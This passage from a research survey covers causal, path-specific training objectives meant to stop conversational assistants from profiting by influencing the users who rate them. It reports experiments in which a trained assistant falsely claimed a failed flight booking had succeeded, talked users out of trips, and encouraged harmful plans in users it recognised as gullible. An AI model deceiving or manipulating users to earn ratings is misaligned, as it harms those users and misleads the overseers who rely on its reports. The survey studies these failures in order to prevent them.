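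Few of these tools cover agents that act many times. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) is the closest work. It uses data from 2,850 people followed through four rounds of a heart study to estimate how much smoking changes blood pressure through its effect on body mass. The estimated reduction was 1.82 mm Hg with simple regressions and 0.65 mm Hg with more flexible ones, so the choice of equations mattered a good deal even with the same graph.

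Ou and colleagues also let researchers relax the assumption of independence across counterfactual worlds by specifying how much average outcomes differ between people whose mediator took a given value and people whose mediator didn't. So far this works only for categorical variables and a restricted set of path-specific effects. They warn that longer studies require estimates for many treatment histories, some of which are rare in the data. Four rounds of smoking or not smoking give 16 possible histories, while a recommender that picks one of ten article types ten times has ten billion, almost none of which will appear in its logs.

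## Applying the method to conversational assistants

A conversational assistant writes its own replies, so its logs cover even less of what it might do than a recommender's logs would. Its users often supply the ratings that developers train it on, and it can affect them in more ways than a list of posts can.

### One exchange as a causal graph

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to New York. The decision is the assistant's reply, including whatever it does with its tools. The reply affects the task result, which is whether the user has a ticket, and the user's beliefs, mood, wishes and trust in the assistant. These determine the rating, which is the utility.

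In the recommender's graph, posts affected clicks directly as well as through opinions, so a designer could block the path through opinions and still reward the direct effect. In the assistant's graph, the ticket affects the rating only if the user knows about it, and the reply affects the rating only if the user reads it, so every path to the rating runs through the user's mind. If the designer blocks all these paths, every reply scores the same. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the user's state may respond to the reply, or connect the task result to the score in some other way.

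Because the user reads the reply before rating it, manipulation can pay off within a single step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare the usual method of training language models on human feedback to a "final reward", which scores each step by the preferences the person ends up with:

Σₜ R(θ_H, t)

Here θ_H is the person's cognitive state at the end. In the earlier example, Bob objects to conspiracy theories until seeing one changes his views. If he rates it only after that change, he approves of it, so even a system that plans only one step ahead does best by showing it. For the same reason, MONA, which removes the incentive to plan beyond the current step, does not stop flattery.

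### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations lasted one or two steps. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the settings at the start.

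In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, because they rated it highly when it did.

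Most real users would not reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues also trained the chatbot with only 2% of users rewarding them. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

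Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the therapy chatbot from manipulating users, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the filter stopped the assistant from lying but led it to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little difference between the manipulative models and the original.

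These experiments show what training can produce when some users reward harmful replies. They don't show how often real users do so.

### Evidence from real users

The best evidence on real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The study looked for three risks: that the assistant distorts a user's picture of reality, that a user hands over moral judgements to it, and that a user lets it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

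Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It usually arose because Claude agreed with the user's existing beliefs, and seldom because it made something up. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret a conversation may never return to it to say so.

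Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer who trained on these ratings alone might therefore reward the assistant for taking such risks. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

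Developers usually train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more replies didn't make the chosen ones much more or less risky. So the preference model's scores didn't favour risky replies, as users apparently do, but they didn't penalise them either.

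An experiment can show more directly how a reply affects the person who rates it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an assistant. Half got a version that affirmed what they had done. These people rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality and trusted the assistant more.

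Since Cheng and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, the affirming replies caused both the change in judgement and the higher ratings. But people may have given higher ratings because they enjoyed the praise, rather than because their judgement had changed. Separating these explanations requires the same assumptions as any other mediation analysis, because the experiment didn't randomize the change in judgement.

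Newer experiments confirm that assistants can change people's beliefs and behaviour when instructed to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over, or read cards that favoured one side. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. How often the model used these tactics did not reliably predict how much people changed. Penalising recognisable tactics might therefore do little to reduce a model's influence.

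A hidden goal can also change an assistant's tactics, even when the assistant isn't told to manipulate anyone. In tests described in *CogManip* (2026), researchers told the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to prioritise outcomes such as steering the user towards one option or keeping the conversation going. The model often turned to emotional strategies that weakened the user's resistance. These goals came from a prompt, whereas an assistant trained on ratings would have to learn them.

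### Four approximations

A developer could try to prevent an assistant from benefiting from manipulation by changing who judges its replies or when they judge them. Four ways to do this somewhat resemble a path-specific objective, and they reward different behaviour.

Go back to the flight to New York, and suppose the booking tool has failed. The assistant can report the failure and give the airline's phone number, in which case the user will phone and get a ticket. It can claim that the booking succeeded. Or it can talk the user out of the trip. With invented scores out of 10, the judges might rate these replies as follows:

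| Judge | Report the failure | Claim success | Talk the user out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, straight away | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| A rater who sees only the booking record | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A simulated user with the original wishes | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| The user, after the departure date | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| A check for a ticket on the day | 10 | 0 | 0 |

One method uses a rater who has not read the reply, and imputes to them the beliefs, mood and trust of somebody the assistant has not tried to persuade. This cuts every path from the assistant's words through the reader to the rating, and keeps the path through the task result. But no booking exists when this rater scores the replies, so all three get a 2 and the assistant has no reason to prefer the honest one. The method also doesn't work when the user wanted the text itself, such as an explanation or advice.

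A developer could instead show the rater an edited version with the flattery and pressure removed, but the assistant could still gain by choosing which facts to mention. Williams and colleagues' filter was another compromise, because the language model judging the conversations was given the persuasive text but lacked the user's reasons for liking it. The filter caught the lies, which are easy to recognise as harmful, but missed the subtler steering.

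The developer can score replies using a simulated user who keeps the real user's wishes from before the conversation but whose beliefs can change in response to the reply. This removes the path through changed wishes, so the score for talking the user out of the trip falls from 6 to 3. The path through beliefs remains, so the false claim still scores 9. Freezing beliefs as well would remove that advantage, but the assistant would then get no credit for telling the user anything, just as an online tutor would get none for teaching.

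Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe what is needed to predict how people would judge replies they haven't seen. In their graph, a prompt and two replies lead to the rater's two hidden rewards, R and R′, which influence which reply the rater prefers. The chance of preferring the first is σ(R − R′), where σ converts any number into a probability. The developer needs data that cover the relevant combinations of features, and needs to know about anything that affects both what people ask and what they like. Medical experts, for example, may ask harder questions and also prefer more technical answers. If the data don't record who is an expert, a preference model may predict that everyone likes technical answers to hard questions.

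Preference data can reveal only differences between rewards for the same prompt, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the choice unchanged. Those differences would be enough to choose between two replies for the same imputed user. A more serious problem is that people rate replies after reading them. The graph used by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar has no separate variable for the reader's mood or beliefs after reading, so the rewards they recover include the replies' effects on the reader. A simulated user trained on these ratings could be as easy to flatter as a real one.

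**The same user, judging later.** This method uses the user's actual rating, not an imputed one, but collects it after the effects of the reply have worn off or events have corrected them. The rating for the false claim drops to 0 when the user arrives at the airport and learns the truth, but talking them out of the trip scores 8 because they stayed at home and don't regret it. The method therefore still rewards lasting changes in the user.

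The rated Claude conversations show a similar split. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave a thumbs-up much less often than average, and many expressed regret. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than average, and most still held those beliefs. These ratings didn't come after a fixed delay, so they are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that waiting helps most with mistakes people eventually notice.

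The developer can ignore the user's rating and check directly whether the user has a ticket. This cuts the paths through the user's opinion of the assistant, and only the honest reply scores well. But that reply still works through the user's beliefs, since it gets them to phone the airline, and the assistant could also gain by frightening them into phoning. The developer also has to check the result against the original request. A user who has been talked out of the trip no longer wants a ticket, so a check against their present wishes would not reveal a problem.

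Direct checks work best where the risk is lowest. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether someone was right to leave their partner. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development.

For the flight, the developer could combine two of the methods by giving the simulated user both the original wishes and the contents of the booking record. The simulated user would then know that the claim of success was false, and if it scored that reply below 4, reporting the failure would rank first. Of these options, this is probably the closest to a path-specific objective that still rewards honesty. It imputes true beliefs where the truth is known and original wishes elsewhere.

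None of the four methods protects users from harmful replies that score well for other reasons, but warning users might. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out an assistant's manipulative tactics during the conversation. On a 100-point scale, people who saw these warnings moved 3.3 points towards the belief that the assistant was promoting, while people who did not see them moved 15.3 points. The interface does not change the assistant's incentives. If developers trained the assistant on ratings from people who used the interface, training would reward tactics that the interface missed.

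### Counterfactual report coordinates

The closest existing work on language models separates approved from blocked influence on the assistant itself. Models often give up a correct answer when a user insists it is wrong. Developers want a model to resist mere insistence but still change its answer when the user offers evidence, and training for one can damage the other. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, developed a method that achieves both, at least on small models.

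The researchers first needed cases in which it was clear whether a user's disagreement was evidence. In their test, a hidden fact has two equally likely values, A and B. The model sees signals with stated reliabilities, so anyone can calculate the correct probability of each value. A user then disagrees with the model, and the prompt also states the user's reliability.

For example, suppose the signals favour A by 3 to 1, which makes A 75% likely, but the user says B. If the user is right only half the time, their statement isn't evidence either way, and A stays at 75%. If the user is right 90% of the time, their statement favours B by 9 to 1. The odds of A against B become 3 to 9, A falls to 25%, and the model should switch to B. The user says the same thing in both cases, so a model can't succeed by always agreeing or always keeping its original answer.

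Next, Yang and Yeung looked for where in the model the answer is determined. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which outputs a long list of numbers called activations. They ran the model on two prompts that led to opposite answers and copied activations from one run into the other. In a model with 7 billion parameters, doing this at layer 24 of 28 switched the answer 95% of the time. Copying from a run with the same answer changed it only 3% of the time. Most of the effect came from 16 of the thousands of directions in which the activations can vary. They call these 16 directions the answer's report coordinates.

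The method, which they call a clamp, uses two runs:

1. Rewrite the prompt without the pressure but with all the evidence.
2. Run the model on this neutral prompt and record its activations in the late layers.
3. Run it on the original prompt and replace the activations in those layers with the recorded ones.

The result is a nested counterfactual, Y(p, C(n)). Y is the model's answer to the pressured prompt p when the activations C are set to the values they would take under the neutral prompt n. Pressure can't affect the answer through those activations, but evidence still can because it appears in both prompts. A developer can compute this answer by running the model twice, which isn't possible with a person.

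Yang and Yeung compared the clamp with several alternatives:

| Method | Kept its answer under pressure | Updated on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28% | 88% |
| Adding a fixed direction to the activations | 53% | 57% |
| Training only to resist pressure | 100% | 1% |
| Clamp, all late-layer activations | 100% | 100% |
| Clamp, 16 directions only | 88% | 90% |
| Single-run version | 73% | 97% |

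The model trained only to resist had learned never to change its answer, so a test that measured only flattery would have given it a perfect score. The clamp's perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because copying all the late activations from the neutral run more or less makes the model give its answer to the neutral prompt. A developer could get much the same answer by using that prompt in the first place. Yang and Yeung present the result as an upper bound, not a finished product. The version with 16 directions is more informative about how the model works, and the single-run version, a small trained module that doesn't need a neutral prompt, is closer to something a developer could deploy.

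The clamp also worked on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Models from three families gave in to a user's insistence 58% to 90% of the time without the clamp and never with it. When a model started with a wrong answer and received a reliable correction while the user pushed a different wrong answer, it followed the correction 68% to 87% of the time with the clamp and 57% to 73% without it. The researchers wrote or inserted the corrections themselves, so this test did not use fully natural conversations.

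All the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants are likely to have. The method also depends on separating pressure from evidence in the prompt. If a user writes "I'm a cardiologist and I'm telling you you're wrong", the same words may be both pressure and evidence, so deleting them to remove the pressure would also remove the evidence.

The clamp keeps user pressure from changing the model's reports, but it doesn't stop the model from manipulating the user. It may help users indirectly, since an assistant that keeps to its honest answer won't confirm their mistakes just because they insist. But the user with the failed booking never pressured the assistant. It lied because lying had brought better ratings. Removing pressure from the prompt would leave the assistant with the same incentive to change what the user believed.

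### Training for counterfactual invariance

Other researchers have built similar comparisons into training, in one approach by correcting the preference model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs of replies that differ in one feature, such as flattery, to measure how far preference models favour that feature compared with people. It then proposes adding training examples that penalise the bias. This would reduce the reward for flattery, but the method only corrects biases towards features that somebody has thought to list.

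In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed how the assistant itself is trained. They were concerned that a model may give worse or more stereotyped advice depending on a user's race or gender, even when these don't matter to the question. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They acknowledge that people could contest these labels. People could also contest labels on causal paths.

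The researchers first trained a small model by ordinary reinforcement learning on a preference model's scores. Its answers scored better overall, but the differences between groups grew, partly because the preference model's scores varied with the race or gender in the prompt.

This makes it hard to compare answers to two different prompts. Suppose the preference model adds 2 points to every answer whenever the prompt mentions a man. Two equally good sets of answers would then seem to differ by 2 points. The most successful method therefore scores both sets under the same prompt, where the extra points cancel. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the model's answers to them, r the preference model's score, and τ a rule that swaps words such as "he" and "she". The method penalises

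½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

The penalty is zero if answers written for one group would score as well as answers written for the other, once the wording has been adjusted.

Demir and colleagues compared this method with three others. All four slowed the growth of the differences, but none prevented it. The preference model still favoured different answers for different groups, so the reward still encouraged the differences that the penalty discouraged. A path-specific objective is supposed to avoid this conflict by removing the unwanted gain from the reward. One of the other methods, which made the model's word-by-word predictions similar for both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but much less well on open-ended answers. A developer checking whether an assistant had stopped manipulating people would similarly need to examine whole conversations.

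The study examined how users' characteristics affect an assistant's answers. It didn't measure how the assistant influences users, but its comparison under a single prompt could be useful for conversations. A developer could take replies written for a user before and after persuasion and score both as replies to the user before persuasion. Replies that appealed only to the persuaded user would then lose their advantage.

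### What a full objective would need

Nobody appears to have trained a language model on a full path-specific objective. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on the river example and the simulated news site. Work on language models so far covers only parts of the problem. Williams and colleagues cite the objective as one of several proposed remedies, but think it is unclear whether any would be enough without unrealistic assumptions.

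The first thing missing is a model of the user that can predict how each possible reply would change a person's beliefs, mood, trust and wishes, and what these would have been under a baseline reply. Ratings alone don't contain this information. Such a model would also be dangerous. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that knows a person's biases and emotional weak points could use them to write the most persuasive message possible. Developers could reduce this risk by using the model only for scoring and keeping it away from the assistant, but the assistant might still identify vulnerable users without it, as the therapy chatbot did from a few details in their background.

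The method is harder still to apply to long conversations. Suppose the assistant talks the user out of New York, and the user writes, "All right, what about Miami?" The assistant needs the information in this message, but the message is also a product of the assistant's influence. To score the assistant against the user's original wishes, the developer would have to simulate the rest of the conversation with a user who still wanted New York and never asked about Miami, which would change both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Some of the most worrying patterns in the Claude data developed over dozens or hundreds of exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, the process was too unstable to produce noticeably more harmful behaviour than one or two steps had.

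Many assistants also remember their users between conversations. If this one stores the user's preference for Miami, the next conversation will begin with that preference. A developer who used the preferences at the start of each conversation as the baseline would then mistake the assistant's earlier influence for the user's own taste, just as an operator would by using yesterday's recommender as the baseline. The developer could keep a dated record of what the user wanted before each conversation. But after a year, some of those wishes would be out of date for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and the record wouldn't show which.
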